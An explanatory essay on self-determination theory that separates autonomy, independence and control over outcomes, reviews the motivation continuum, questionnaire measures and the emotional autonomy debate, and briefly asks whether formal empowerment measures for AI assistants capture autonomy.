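# Autonomy, independence and control in self-determination theory, and what formal empowerment measures

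## The theory and the question

Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation and well-being. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, of the University of Rochester, developed it from experiments Deci began in the 1970s, and psychologists now apply it to schools, workplaces, medicine, sport and family life. Its central concept is autonomy, by which Deci and Ryan mean acting for reasons one endorses. Psychologists who study adolescence, however, at first took autonomy to mean independence, as Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste recount in *Autonomy in adolescence* (2024), and in everyday speech an autonomous person is often someone who can get things done.

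An invented example shows how autonomy differs from independence. A woman has her brother manage her money. She knows that he is careful and she is not, and she thinks the arrangement is wise. She depends on him, but she does so autonomously because she endorses the arrangement. A man manages his own money. He would like some help, and his sister would gladly give it, but he is too ashamed to ask. He is independent but has little autonomy, because he acts out of shame rather than for a reason he endorses.

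We still don't know how much control over outcomes either of them has, meaning how far they can bring about one result rather than another. The woman has given up almost no control if she can take the account back whenever she likes, but a good deal if she has signed papers that let only her brother move the money. Her reasons may be just as much her own in the second case. The man can send every penny where he pleases, but if he doesn't understand his pension, he may be worse placed than she is to retire at sixty.

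In their encyclopedia entry *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) write that people can easily be "autonomously dependent" on their partners. *On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning* (Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues) describes a girl who consults her parents because she values their opinion, and a boy who decides alone because his parents think he is old enough and pressure him to.

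In this theory, the man with the bank account counts as pressured even though nobody else is pressing him. Ryan, Deci and colleagues argue in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* that guilt and shame work on a person much as an outside threat does, because he must act or feel bad about himself. The pressure comes from inside him, but he still experiences it as something pushing him.

### From rewards to three needs

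In Deci's early experiments, some people were paid for an activity that already interested them, and afterwards they sometimes showed less interest in it than people who were not paid. Telling people that they had done well could instead increase their interest. In *Brick by Brick*, their history of self-determination theory, Ryan and Deci write that these results prompted the earliest part of the theory, which they set out formally in 1980.

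Many other things turned out to have the same effect as pay. Deci and Ryan (1987) collected the results in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*. A deadline, the threat of an unpleasant noise, a video camera pointed at the participants, and a warning that their work would be evaluated, even when the evaluation was favourable, each lowered people's later interest. Having a choice raised it. In a 1978 experiment, Zuckerman and colleagues let college students pick which puzzles to work on and how long to spend on each. Each student in a comparison group was matched to one of these students but had no say. The students who had chosen were more motivated in a later session.

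Two needs explained most of this pattern. Pay and surveillance made people feel pushed, which pointed to a need for autonomy. Praise made them feel capable, which pointed to a need for competence. Praise raised interest only when people also felt that they were acting freely, so neither need could replace the other. A third need, for relatedness, shows most clearly in research on internalisation, the process of making an outside reason one's own. Ryan and Deci report that internalisation goes badly when people feel alienated from whoever is trying to pass the value on.

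In their book *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2017) describe the theory's three needs. Autonomy is the need to regulate one's own actions and endorse them wholeheartedly. Competence is the need to feel effective in the parts of life that matter. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to others, which includes helping them as well as being cared for by them.

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, use "need" only for what nobody can do without. An earlier tradition, which goes back to the psychologist Henry Murray in the 1930s, counted almost anything that moves people to act as a need, including greed and the wish to dominate, which plenty of people do well without satisfying. Deci and Ryan hold that psychological health requires all three of their needs to be met, and that "one or two are not enough". On this view, a woman who is successful and has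 devoted friends but does everything out of guilt cannot be fully well, even if she thinks autonomy is overrated. Ryan and Deci compare the needs to vitamin C, since people who go without it for long enough get scurvy whatever they believe about vitamins.

That claim is bold and hard to test. If someone seems to thrive with a need unmet, a defender can always reply that the person isn't really thriving, or that the need is being met in some way the observer has missed. Ryan and Deci say they frame their propositions so that evidence could count against them, and they point to several decades of challenges that the theory has so far survived. How well this answers the objection depends on the kind of evidence involved.

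### Having control and being controlled

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "control", which has two opposing meanings. Having control means being able to bring about the result one wants. Being controlled, in Deci and Ryan's sense, means acting under pressure, whether from other people or from one's own guilt, shame or need for approval. The man with the bank account has control over the money and is also controlled in what he does with it.

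Psychologists had studied the first meaning for years before Deci and Ryan took up the second. Julian Rotter's "locus of control", from the 1960s, concerns whether people believe that results depend on what they do. People who don't believe this tend to give up. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) explain that this belief separates motivated people from unmotivated ones, and that self-determination theory further divides motivated people into those who endorse what they are doing and those who feel made to do it.

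Piecework shows why the further distinction is necessary. A worker who earns a fixed sum for each shirt knows exactly how her effort turns into money and may be very good at the job. She has almost complete control over what she earns. She may also hate the work and do it only to pay the rent. Deci and Ryan give a starker example, a person with anorexia who refuses food. The person acts intentionally and gets the intended result, but feels compelled. They borrow a word from the psychologist Richard deCharms and call people in this position "pawns" to the outcomes they are trying to achieve.

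Deci and Ryan also give an example about reliance, in which a patient follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. They say that he is not yet acting autonomously, but will be once he grasps the suggestion as his own solution. The suggestion comes from someone else in both cases, but his reason for following it changes.

Some terms in the theory's own questionnaires are easy to misread. The "control orientation" score in the General Causality Orientations Scale measures how far people take their cues from rewards, pressures and powerful others, not how far they feel in charge. A separate score, the "impersonal orientation", measures the sense that one cannot affect what happens. It helps to call the ability to affect what happens "control over outcomes" and being motivated by pressure "controlled motivation".

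### Measuring well-being and reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, gave three common well-being scales to 573 teenagers from Shanghai and a rural area. For self-esteem, the teenagers rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. For depression, they reported how often they had experienced each of twelve symptoms in the past week. For vitality, they rated seven statements about feeling energetic and alive over the past few months. Van Petegem and colleagues used shorter scales for self-esteem ("I like the person I am") and depression. On their depression scale, the highest answer means the symptom was present on five to seven days of the week. Other researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people to judge their life as a whole rather than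 particular feelings.

All of these are self-reports. That is reasonable for something like vitality, but it creates a problem when the supposed cause is measured in the same questionnaire. Chen and colleagues measured need satisfaction with statements such as "I feel close and connected with other people who are important to me", and the whole booklet took about 35 minutes. A teenager who was in a good mood that morning would probably tick higher numbers throughout, so some of the link between the scores for cause and outcome will be due to mood.

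Researchers usually measure such a link with the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that the two scores have no straight-line relationship. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of .67 between need satisfaction and well-being, and one of −.07 between making decisions without one's parents and well-being. The second is close enough to zero that chance could have produced it.

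A correlation of .67 is large by the statistician Jacob Cohen's 1988 rule of thumb, which counts .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* criticises these values because Cohen arrived at them mainly by impression. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* recommends judging effects against familiar benchmarks or by their concrete consequences instead. It also warns against the common habit of squaring the correlation, which can make a real effect look trivial. Even a correlation of .05, which is too small to matter on any one occasion, may add up over many occasions.

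If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that, among people who are above average on one, the share who are also above average on the other is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is about 73 in 100 people for r = .67, 57 for r = .21, and 48 for r = −.07, which is close to the 50 expected if the two were unrelated.

The same formula implies that, at a correlation of .67, about 27 in 100 people with below-average need satisfaction would still have above-average well-being. This doesn't refute Deci and Ryan, because a score slightly below average is very different from a need that has gone unmet for years. But a correlation, even a large one, is much weaker evidence that nobody can be well without all three needs being met than that more satisfaction goes with more well-being.

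Researchers also use regression to test whether one factor still matters once they take others into account. A standardised regression coefficient, usually written β, is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay fixed. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are.) Statisticians call holding the other predictors fixed "controlling for" them, which is a different sense of "control" from the others in this report.

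With two predictors the arithmetic is short. Let a be the correlation of the first predictor with the outcome, b the correlation of the second with the outcome, and c the correlation between the two predictors. Then

β for the first predictor = (a − bc) / (1 − c²).

Chen and colleagues asked the teenagers why they made some decisions alone. Endorsed reasons, such as "because it is personally important to me", had a correlation of .21 with well-being and .40 with need satisfaction. Using these and the .67 correlation between need satisfaction and well-being, the formula gives a coefficient of (.21 − .67 × .40) / (1 − .40²), or about −.07, for endorsed reasons and about .70 for need satisfaction. So among teenagers whose needs were equally well met, those with more endorsed reasons did not have higher well-being.

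This result is roughly what Deci and Ryan would predict. They think that endorsed reasons do people good through the three needs, so endorsement should have little remaining effect once the needs are held fixed. But the numbers would look much the same if the influence ran the other way, with satisfied teenagers finding it easier to endorse what they do. Chen and colleagues tested this possibility with a model that reversed the order, but data from a single sitting cannot really distinguish between the two.

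When researchers write that something "uniquely" predicts well-being, they mean that its coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero when the other predictors are held fixed. They often also report how much of the variation between people all the predictors account for together. In Van Petegem and colleagues' study of 707 Belgian students, the predictors accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in well-being. That is respectable for this kind of research, but about three quarters of the variation is still due to other causes and measurement error.

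### Two things called empowerment

Researchers who study artificial agents use a formal measure called empowerment. It is the channel capacity, in bits, from an agent's actions to future states, or roughly how many different futures the agent can reliably choose between. Some have proposed that AI assistants should aim to increase the empowerment of the people they help. This raises the question of whether empowerment measures a person's autonomy or only their control over outcomes.

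That question is easy to miss because "empowerment" has two meanings. Ryan and Deci's encyclopedia entry lists "Empowerment" as a synonym for self-determination theory, alongside "Individual Autonomy" and "Motivation", without defining it separately. In that use, the word refers to a theory about whether people endorse what they do. It also refers to a quantity that anyone could calculate for the woman with the bank account without asking why she handed it to her brother.

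## Autonomy as endorsing one's reasons

Someone who endorses a reason for acting, as the woman with the bank account does, would still stand by it after thinking it through. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, a philosophical term for being ruled by something other than oneself. A man who gives up his wallet at gunpoint does so intentionally, but he minds having to act for that reason.

Most reasons fall somewhere between these two cases, and Deci and Ryan distinguish several degrees.

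### Five reasons to go running

A woman who runs three mornings a week might do it for pleasure, for benefits she values, out of guilt, or because she feels forced. *Sprint Interval Training and Continuous Aerobic Exercise Training Have Similar Effects*, a trial with patients who had major depression, used separate questions for each of these reasons for exercising.

If she runs because her employer pays a bonus to staff who log enough miles, or because her husband nags her, her motivation is *external*. She will probably stop running when the bonus or the nagging stops.

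If she runs because she would feel like a failure if she stayed in bed, her motivation is *introjected*. She now enforces the rule herself, having taken it in without really accepting it. Chen and colleagues, borrowing an image from the psychotherapist Fritz Perls, describe such a rule as swallowed whole but never digested.

Her motivation is *identified* if she runs because she cares about her health and thinks running is good for it, even if she dislikes the running itself. *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum* (Sheldon, Osin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of changing a baby's nappy, which parents do willingly because they care about the baby.

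*Integrated* motivation also requires the reason to fit with the other things she values. Perhaps she believes in running but also wants to have breakfast with her children, and the two keep clashing. Once she has weighed the two and settled on an arrangement she is happy with, she can run without inner conflict.

Finally, she may simply like running. That is *intrinsic* motivation, where the activity needs no further purpose.

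External and introjected motivation make up controlled motivation, and the other three types make up autonomous motivation. (Researchers often add "amotivation", for people who have no real reason. One of Sheldon and colleagues' statements for it is "Honestly, I don't know why".) Only the last of the five types requires enjoyment. This matters for a theory about depending on other people, because much of what people do with and for each other isn't fun, and under the theory they can still do it autonomously.

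Internalisation turns one of these reasons into another. The woman might start running because her doctor told her to and will ask about it at the next appointment. Later she feels bad when she misses a day. Later still she notices that she can climb the stairs without stopping, and she begins to care about that for its own sake. People can skip stages or get stuck at one, and someone who has fully accepted the case for running may never come to like it.

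### Why guilt counts as pressure

The guilty runner counts as pressured for the same reason as the man who was too ashamed to ask his sister for help. A pill that removed her guilt would also remove her reason for running, just as cancelling the bonus would remove the reason of someone who runs for the money. A woman who runs because she values her health would still run after taking the pill.

The argument applies to guilt as a reason for acting, not to guilt as a feeling. Anyone who cares about keeping promises will feel guilty about breaking one, and that guilt is a sign that they hold the value. The two are hard to separate in a questionnaire, as Chen and colleagues found. They expected guilt and shame to go with lower need satisfaction. This was true of teenagers who left decisions to their parents for such reasons, but teenagers who would have felt bad about *not* deciding for themselves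 had higher need satisfaction.

When Chen and colleagues looked more closely, they found this only among teenagers who also valued deciding for themselves (β = .21). Among the others, the coefficient was −.08, too close to zero to be meaningful. They suggest that a teenager who wants to make her own decisions may take a twinge of guilt as a useful sign that she is drifting from something she cares about. They call this explanation speculative, and they looked for the pattern only after a result surprised them, so the evidence isn't strong. But the pattern is what one would expect if guilt sometimes replaces a value and sometimes accompanies one.

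Guilt can also motivate people, at least for a while. *A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods* (Howard, Gagné and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of competitive swimmers in which introjected motivation predicted who would still be swimming after one year but not after two. External motivation had no clear effect over the first year but predicted dropping out over two.

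### A need and a kind of motivation

Deci and Ryan use the word "autonomy" both for a need and for a kind of motivation. The need is met when a person feels free and willing in what she does over some stretch of life. Autonomous motivation concerns her reasons for a particular act. *Autonomy Deeply Considered* (Bradshaw and Ryan, 2026), a recent statement of the theory, still describes autonomy both as a basic need and as a defining feature of the best kinds of motivation.

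A person can endorse her reasons for one activity even if her need for autonomy is poorly met overall. The runner may run for reasons she fully endorses and then spend the day in a warehouse where a supervisor times her breaks. Chen and colleagues measured satisfaction of the need with general statements such as "I can do what I am really interested in", and measured motives by asking teenagers about particular family decisions. The correlation between satisfaction of the need and how far teenagers endorsed their reasons was only .13 for decisions they made alone and .17 for decisions they left to their parents. Part of the explanation must be that a few family decisions make up only a small part of anyone's life.

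If the need for autonomy and autonomous motivation were the same thing, acting for endorsed reasons would satisfy the need by definition. Deci and Ryan want this to be an empirical finding, so they must be able to measure the two separately.

Bradshaw and Ryan also distinguish autonomy from things people confuse with it, including independence, individualism and free will. The theory draws on philosophy in allowing an autonomous choice to have causes.

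### Frankfurt and Dworkin on endorsement

In their 2006 essay *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy*, Ryan and Deci rely partly on two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Both tried to explain how an action can be a person's own even though all her desires have causes.

Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper that people have desires about their desires. A man addicted to a drug wants to take it. He may also want not to act on that desire, so that when he takes the drug he is moved by a desire he rejects. Another addict may have an equally strong craving and be happy to have it. Neither could stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks that only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

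Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s. One of his examples is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens. While the song lasts, he begs them to let him go. Keeping him tied restricts his freedom, but it also respects his own view about which of his desires he should act on.

Dworkin also thought it hopeless to define autonomy as freedom from influence. Everyone gets their language, tastes and most of their principles from other people, so if acting on reasons that came from others ruled out autonomy, nobody would ever have acted autonomously. A driver who thinks traffic lights are a good idea gives up no autonomy by stopping at a red one. The runner can likewise follow her doctor's advice autonomously, like the patient who comes to see his therapist's suggestion as his own solution.

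Chen and colleagues separate who makes a decision from why. A teenager might let his parents plan his holiday because he trusts their judgement, because he would feel disloyal if he objected, or because he thinks they would appreciate him less if he did. He might also plan it himself because he values doing so, because he wants to prove he can, or because nobody will help.

Some kinds of influence do seem to undermine a reason, though. If the doctor invented the high blood pressure to get her running, her endorsement rests on a lie. Dworkin's early account therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that the endorsement must not result from deception or manipulation. Self-determination theory's questionnaires have no such requirement. The deceived runner would sincerely say that running is personally important to her, and someone whose values were shaped by oppression might be just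 as sincere about what matters to them.

A well-known objection to this approach is that if a desire becomes mine because I have a higher desire that approves of it, something has to make the higher desire mine as well, and adding another desire above that one only repeats the problem. Frankfurt came to say that the series stops when a person is wholehearted, with no remaining conflict about what she wants. Deci and Ryan's integrated motivation is close to this, because it depends on whether a reason fits with everything else she cares about rather than on whether a higher desire approves of it.

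I think that reply is reasonable in theory, but researchers rarely measure integration. Chen and colleagues left it out because they doubted that sixteen-year-olds had reflected enough. Sheldon and colleagues left it out because they consider it very hard to measure and doubt its validity. Howard and colleagues note that scales often omit it because people's answers don't distinguish it from neighbouring types. In practice, "endorsed" usually means identified or intrinsic, so the studies don't test the part of the theory that best answers the philosophers.

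Frankfurt's test and the questionnaires can also give different results for the same person. A runner might know that only guilt gets her out of bed and be glad that it does. By Frankfurt's test she endorses being moved by guilt, but she would still score high on introjected motivation in a questionnaire. Dworkin had changed his mind by 1988, when he argued that autonomy is the *capacity* to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them, whether or not one identifies with them at the moment. Self-determination theory remains closer to his earlier view.

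### Turning endorsement into a number

Chen and colleagues first asked teenagers who decides on each of 24 family matters, from pocket money to after-school courses. Each teenager then listed the three matters on which they had the most say and rated possible reasons for deciding alone, from 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true). The reasons covered three kinds of motive, with six statements for each, though the researchers later dropped one statement that fitted badly. The teenagers then did the same for the three matters on which their parents had the most say.

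An index combines the average ratings:

index = 3 × identified − 1 × introjected − 2 × external.

The score runs from −12 to 12. The weights add up to zero, so a teenager who gives the same rating to everything scores 0 whether that rating is 1 or 5. This usefully cancels out the habit of ticking high numbers, but it also gives the same score to people in different situations.

| Identified | Introjected | External | Index |
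|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The teenagers in the top two rows value their decisions equally, and the second scores lower only because of the pressure, which is the difference the index is meant to capture. The third teenager has the highest possible guilt rating but still gets the same index score as the first.

The real data have this problem too. For decisions left to parents, the correlation between the index and the introjected rating was −.05, so a high score was almost no guide to how guilty a teenager felt. The formula subtracts guilt, but teenagers who felt guiltier also tended to value their parents' involvement more, and the formula counts that three times.

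When researchers also measure intrinsic motivation, they usually use a version called the relative autonomy index, which weights intrinsic motivation 2, identified 1, introjected −1 and external −2. Howard and colleagues call these weights relatively arbitrary, but they probably do little harm. Sheldon and colleagues found that students' weighted and unweighted scores correlated at .97 or more in all four of their samples.

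### Do the motives lie on a single line?

Any index of this kind assumes that the motives are ordered from least to most autonomous. The usual check is whether neighbouring types correlate more strongly than distant ones. Chen and colleagues' data on deciding alone fit this pattern. Introjected motives correlated at .52 with external motives and .37 with identified ones, while external and identified motives correlated at −.09.

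Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, applied a stricter test to one questionnaire about work and another about studying. They used Rasch analysis, which tests whether a single underlying quantity could produce all the answers, as skill with numbers might on a good arithmetic test. They found no support for this. They also objected to the index in principle, because it combines a person's scores at several positions on a line into a single position. The runner may love running, value her health and feel guilty on her days off, all at once. They would rather report each motive separately.

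Sheldon and colleagues replied that this was the wrong test. Rasch analysis assumes that answers are unrelated once the underlying quantity is fixed, but answers to questions about guilt will be correlated because the questions are all about guilt. The theory requires the *groups* of questions to fall in order. To test this, they gathered every existing question they could find, reduced them to 35 statements, and gave these to 965 students in the United States and Russia. Some students explained why they had chosen their subject and others why they went to class.

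The groups fell in the predicted order, though along a half-circle. With intrinsic motivation at 0 degrees, identified motivation was at 11, wanting to feel proud at 63, guilt and shame at 103, external motivation at 133 and amotivation at 184. The spacing is very uneven, and a model with equal steps fitted much worse. Guilt and shame are 30 degrees from external motivation and 92 from identified motivation, which supports treating them as a form of pressure. Pride is less clear, because it is slightly closer to identified motivation than to external motivation.

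There are two reasons to be cautious about this map. First, one statement about outside rewards, "money or some other reward", grouped with the valued reasons, and Sheldon and colleagues dropped it on theoretical grounds. A student who picks engineering for the salary might well regard the salary as a value, so the grouping may have been informative. Second, the order was weakly supported among the American students who explained why they went to class. Their identified motives correlated .50 with guilt and only .30 with enjoyment.

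The largest body of evidence comes from *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (Howard, Gagné and Bureau, 2017), which pooled 486 samples with more than 205,000 people. The order of the types held up across scales and areas of life, though the distances between them varied. Introjected motivation correlated at .60 with both external and identified motivation. *A motivational approach to perfectionism and striving for excellence* reports something similar among students, with introjected motives slightly closer to identified ones (.63) than to external ones (.57). If guilt and pride sit halfway between the two, they could just as well be classed as autonomous as controlled. Introjected motivation may fall in the middle partly because many scales mix guilt with pride.

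A single score also loses information. In Howard and colleagues' 2020 comparison of six samples from work, volunteering, school, exercise, physical education and sport, the relative autonomy index explained on average 66 per cent as much of the variation in outcomes as the separate motives did. Sheldon and colleagues are more favourable to the index and say that separate scores add relatively little. Most of their results support this, but in one American sample the index and the students' average rating together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in positive mood, and the separate scores explained a further 7 per cent.

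I think the order is real, but the steps are not equal. The index is a reasonable summary of how far endorsement outweighs pressure, but a poor measure of guilt. For someone who relies on her family both gladly and guiltily, the separate ratings are more useful than the total.

### Can people report their own reasons?

This depends on people knowing why they do things, and sometimes they don't. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. The runner could likewise believe that she runs for her health when she actually runs because everyone in her office does.

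A partial defence of self-determination theory is that its questions are mostly about experience. The runner may not know what caused her to take up running, but she can probably tell whether she feels pushed. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that teenagers are better informants about their own motives than their parents would be. The teenagers could still give flattering answers, since "because it is personally important to me" is a nicer thing to believe about oneself than "because others pressure me to do so". When they explained why they decided things alone, they rated valued reasons 4.18 out of 5 on average and outside pressure 2.14, and some of that gap could be wishful thinking.

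Researchers can also observe behaviour, as Deci's early experiments did by recording whether people kept working on a puzzle when nobody was asking them to. That is a good test of interest, but it would miss the autonomy of a parent who changes nappies willingly but would never do so for fun.

Bradshaw and Ryan write that a few self-report questions can often assess autonomy effectively, because autonomy is so salient to people, but that such measures can't capture the full breadth of the concept. A girl's answers to six statements can show that she values leaving a decision to her parents, but not whether she has weighed this against the other things she wants, or whether her parents told her the truth.

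## Independence as doing without others

Independence means not relying on other people for decisions, help or support. Its opposite is dependence, not heteronomy (Ryan, La Guardia and colleagues, *On the interpersonal regulation of emotions*, 2005). Someone who asks her father to fill in her tax form depends on him for it, whether she welcomes his help or resents needing it.

People can also be independent of some people but not others, and in some matters but not others. A teenager can choose her own clothes, rely on her parents for money and take her troubles only to her best friend. *The Jingle–Jangle Fallacy in Adolescent Autonomy in the Family* (Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and Beyers, 2012) compares two common measures of independence from parents, one of who decides everyday matters and the other of how little a teenager needs her parents' closeness and approval. The correlation between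 them was .08 in one sample of Belgian students and .17 in another, so a teenager who is independent by one measure may well not be by the other.

### Four combinations

People can rely on others or do without them, in each case willingly or under pressure. The table gives two examples of each combination. The examples about the upset teenager come from Van Petegem and colleagues.

| | Managing money | A teenager who is upset |
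|---|---|---|
| Endorsed independence | A woman keeps her own accounts because she likes to know where everything is. | She talks to her boyfriend instead of her parents because she prefers to. |
| Pressured independence | The man with the bank account manages alone out of shame. | She copes without her parents because they are never available. |
| Autonomous reliance | The woman with the bank account gladly leaves it to her brother. | She goes to her parents because she values their relationship. |
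| Pressured reliance | A man leaves his accounts to his mother because she is hurt whenever he suggests a change. | She goes to her parents because they insist on it. |

Pressured independence is easy to miss because it can look like strength from the outside. In *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, Deci and Ryan (2008) mention people who do without others because they think they should, to seem competent or mature, and people who avoid relying on anyone because they have been hurt before. Parents can add to the pressure, like the one Beyers and colleagues imagine snapping, "When will you learn to take care of your own business?!"

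The teenager whose parents are never available is a less clear case. Van Petegem and colleagues count having no other choice as pressure, but nobody is pushing her and she need not feel ashamed. She lacks the option of relying on her parents, but she might still come to think that coping without them suits her.

### From Blos to a questionnaire

The two ideas merged largely through the study of adolescence. In the 1960s the psychoanalyst Peter Blos described the teenage years as a second "individuation". The first takes place in early childhood, when a child comes to see itself as separate from its caregiver. In the second, teenagers give up an idealised picture of their parents and come to need their approval less. Blos expected them to lean more on friends in the meantime, because they could not yet manage entirely alone.

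On this view, people become individuals in their own right by moving away from their parents, so it seemed reasonable to measure that development by how far they had moved away. Steinberg and Silverberg (1986) did so with their 20-statement Emotional Autonomy Scale. *Autonomy and identity*, a study that used the scale, gives some examples. A teenager scores higher by disagreeing with "My parents know everything there is to know about me" and by agreeing with "I have often wondered how my parents act when I am not around".

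Answers like these can have very different causes. A boy who keeps a diary and a boy whose parents haven't asked him a question in months would both say that their parents don't know everything about them.

Steinberg and Silverberg, who built the scale, gave it to 865 children aged 10 to 16, along with measures of resistance to peer pressure and self-reliance. The three did not behave like measures of a single trait. They concluded that most children entering adolescence were exchanging dependence on their parents for dependence on their peers, rather than simply becoming more autonomous. Steinberg and Silverberg therefore already had evidence that relying less on one's parents is not the same as autonomy in general.

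### The detachment debate

Ryan and Lynch (1989), in *Emotional autonomy versus detachment*, argued that teenagers with high scores on the scale had become emotionally detached from their parents, and that the scale measured neither autonomy nor independence. They tested this in three samples. Among 148 younger adolescents, those with higher scores reported poorer attachment to their parents, though not to their friends. Among 193 high-school students, those with higher scores felt more rejected by their parents. Among 104 young adults, those with higher scores had less close families and less accepting parents, and considered themselves less lovable.

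Ryan and Lynch also asked whether people's parents supported their independence. This is probably their best evidence, because a measure of independence ought to give higher scores to people whose parents encourage it. Scores were hardly related to parents' encouragement in the high-school sample, and young adults with more encouragement had lower scores.

Susie Lamborn and Laurence Steinberg replied in 1993 with data on emotional autonomy and parental support among several thousand students aged 14 to 18. Students with high emotional autonomy and little support were doing badly, as Ryan and Lynch would expect. Those with high emotional autonomy and plenty of support reported more distress and behaviour problems than some of the other students, but they were ahead of their peers in academic competence and psychosocial development.

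This is a fair point against Ryan and Lynch, since a teenager who describes his parents as supportive has not obviously detached himself from them. But if a high score is a bad sign in one family and a partly good sign in another, nobody can tell from the score alone whether a teenager has healthy autonomy.

Fuhrman and Holmbeck (1995), in *A Contextual-Moderator Analysis of Emotional Autonomy and Adjustment in Adolescence*, found that high scores went with better adjustment in stressful families and worse adjustment in supportive ones. They agreed with Ryan and Lynch that the scale measures detachment, but thought that detachment could protect a teenager from a difficult home. This is hard to reconcile with Lamborn and Steinberg's finding that the students with little support did badly. A stressful home is not quite the same as an unsupportive parent, which may explain part of the disagreement.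 Neither result shows whether these teenagers kept their distance out of fear or because they had decided, after thinking about it, that it was wise.

In the original study of the scale, the statements within each of its four groups were only loosely related, with reliabilities between .51 and .63 out of a maximum of 1. Konshina and Sadovnikova (2022), in *A Russian Version of the Emotional Autonomy Scale*, describe how a Belgian team later tried to improve the scale by regrouping the statements under two headings, "separation" and "detachment". When Konshina and Sadovnikova tested this version on 222 Moscow pupils, it fitted the data worse than the original four groups, which did not fit well either.

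It isn't clear which statements measure detachment and which measure separation. *Are There Similar or Divergent Transitions to Adulthood in a Mediterranean Context?* counts the group of statements called "parents as people" as detachment, and the groups about no longer idealising or depending on one's parents as separation. In Moscow, however, "parents as people" was the only group with no significant link to emotional distance from the mother. No longer idealising one's parents correlated at −.47 with closeness to her, and no longer depending on them at −.36.

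A better solution is to ask about trust separately. Sugimura, Hihara and colleagues (2022) did this with 14,428 people in Japan aged 12 to 25, in *Profiles of Emotional Separation and Parental Trust from Adolescence to Emerging Adulthood*. One group had separated from their parents and still trusted them, while another had separated without that trust. The first group was the most common from the late teens onwards. Its members were among the most satisfied with their lives, along with a "connected" group who trusted their parents and had separated little.

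The theory that Blos started has also changed. *The role of primary emotions in separation-individuation during emerging adulthood* describes young adults as aiming for a comfortable balance between functioning independently and staying close to their parents.

### "I don't need anyone"

The same confusion appears in research on dependent adults. The Interpersonal Dependency Inventory, which Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues published in 1977, has 48 statements in three parts. One part is called "assertion of autonomy", and Ryan and colleagues quote some of its statements, including "I don't need anyone" and "I prefer to be by myself". Neither statement concerns whether people endorse what they do. Someone who enjoys solitude and someone who avoids company because they expect to be hurt would both agree that they prefer to be by themselves.

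Ryan and colleagues gave the inventory to 195 American students. They also described ten emotional situations, such as feeling overwhelmed or having good news, and asked how much the students would turn to their mother, father, best friend, roommate or "no one". "Assertion of autonomy" correlated at .43 with turning to no one and at −.23 with overall willingness to turn to others. The second correlation is modest, so many people who like their own company probably still call a friend when something terrible happens.

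Another part of Hirschfeld's inventory is called "emotional reliance on others". Ryan and colleagues also call their measure "emotional reliance", but the correlation between the two was −.03. This is because Hirschfeld's statements are about fears, such as imagining the worst when a loved one is late or finding disapproval very painful. Someone may or may not have these fears, regardless of how willing they are to ask others for comfort.

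In psychology, the *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name. The *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two scales measure different things because their names differ.

### Fourteen scales and two dimensions

Van Petegem and colleagues wanted to find out what the many scales in this field measure. They gave eight of them to 707 Belgian students, apparently the same group whose well-being they studied elsewhere, and fourteen to another 783. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that summarise most of the differences between people's answers. A scale's "loading" on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension.

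Two dimensions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the first sample and 58 per cent in the second. Van Petegem and colleagues called them "volition versus pressure" and "distance versus proximity". Volition is their word for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. The table shows some loadings from the second sample.

| Scale | What a high score means | Volition (+) or pressure (−) | Distance (+) or proximity (−) |
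|---|---|---|---|
| Volitional independence | Endorses acting and deciding without parents | .51 | .11 |
| Volitional dependence | Feels free to ask parents for help | .60 | −.52 |
| Detachment | Feels alienated from parents | −.68 | .58 |
| Sociotropy | Needs to please parents to feel worthwhile | −.67 | −.53 |
| Emotional independence | Doesn't need parents' closeness or approval | −.01 | .80 |
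| Independent decision-making | Decides everyday matters alone | .31 | .48 |

Volitional dependence and sociotropy both involve staying close to one's parents, but they are at opposite ends of the first dimension. Detachment involves distance from them and feels much more like pressure than freedom. Volition also predicted well-being better than distance did.

Van Petegem and colleagues rotated the dimensions towards the pattern they expected, which could have made the result fit their theory. To check for this in the first sample, they also used two standard rotations that have no target pattern. These gave nearly the same dimensions, with correlations of at least .98.

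The researchers had expected the second dimension to be independence, but the results didn't fit. Teenagers decide more for themselves as they get older, and age correlated with independent decision-making at .25 in one sample and .27 in the other. Age had almost no correlation with the second dimension. Students who scored high on it tended to be uncomfortable with intimacy, and scores on it correlated at .59 with discomfort about being close to their mothers. The researchers renamed the dimension "distance," which seemed to fit better and matched a dimension that the psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı had already proposed.

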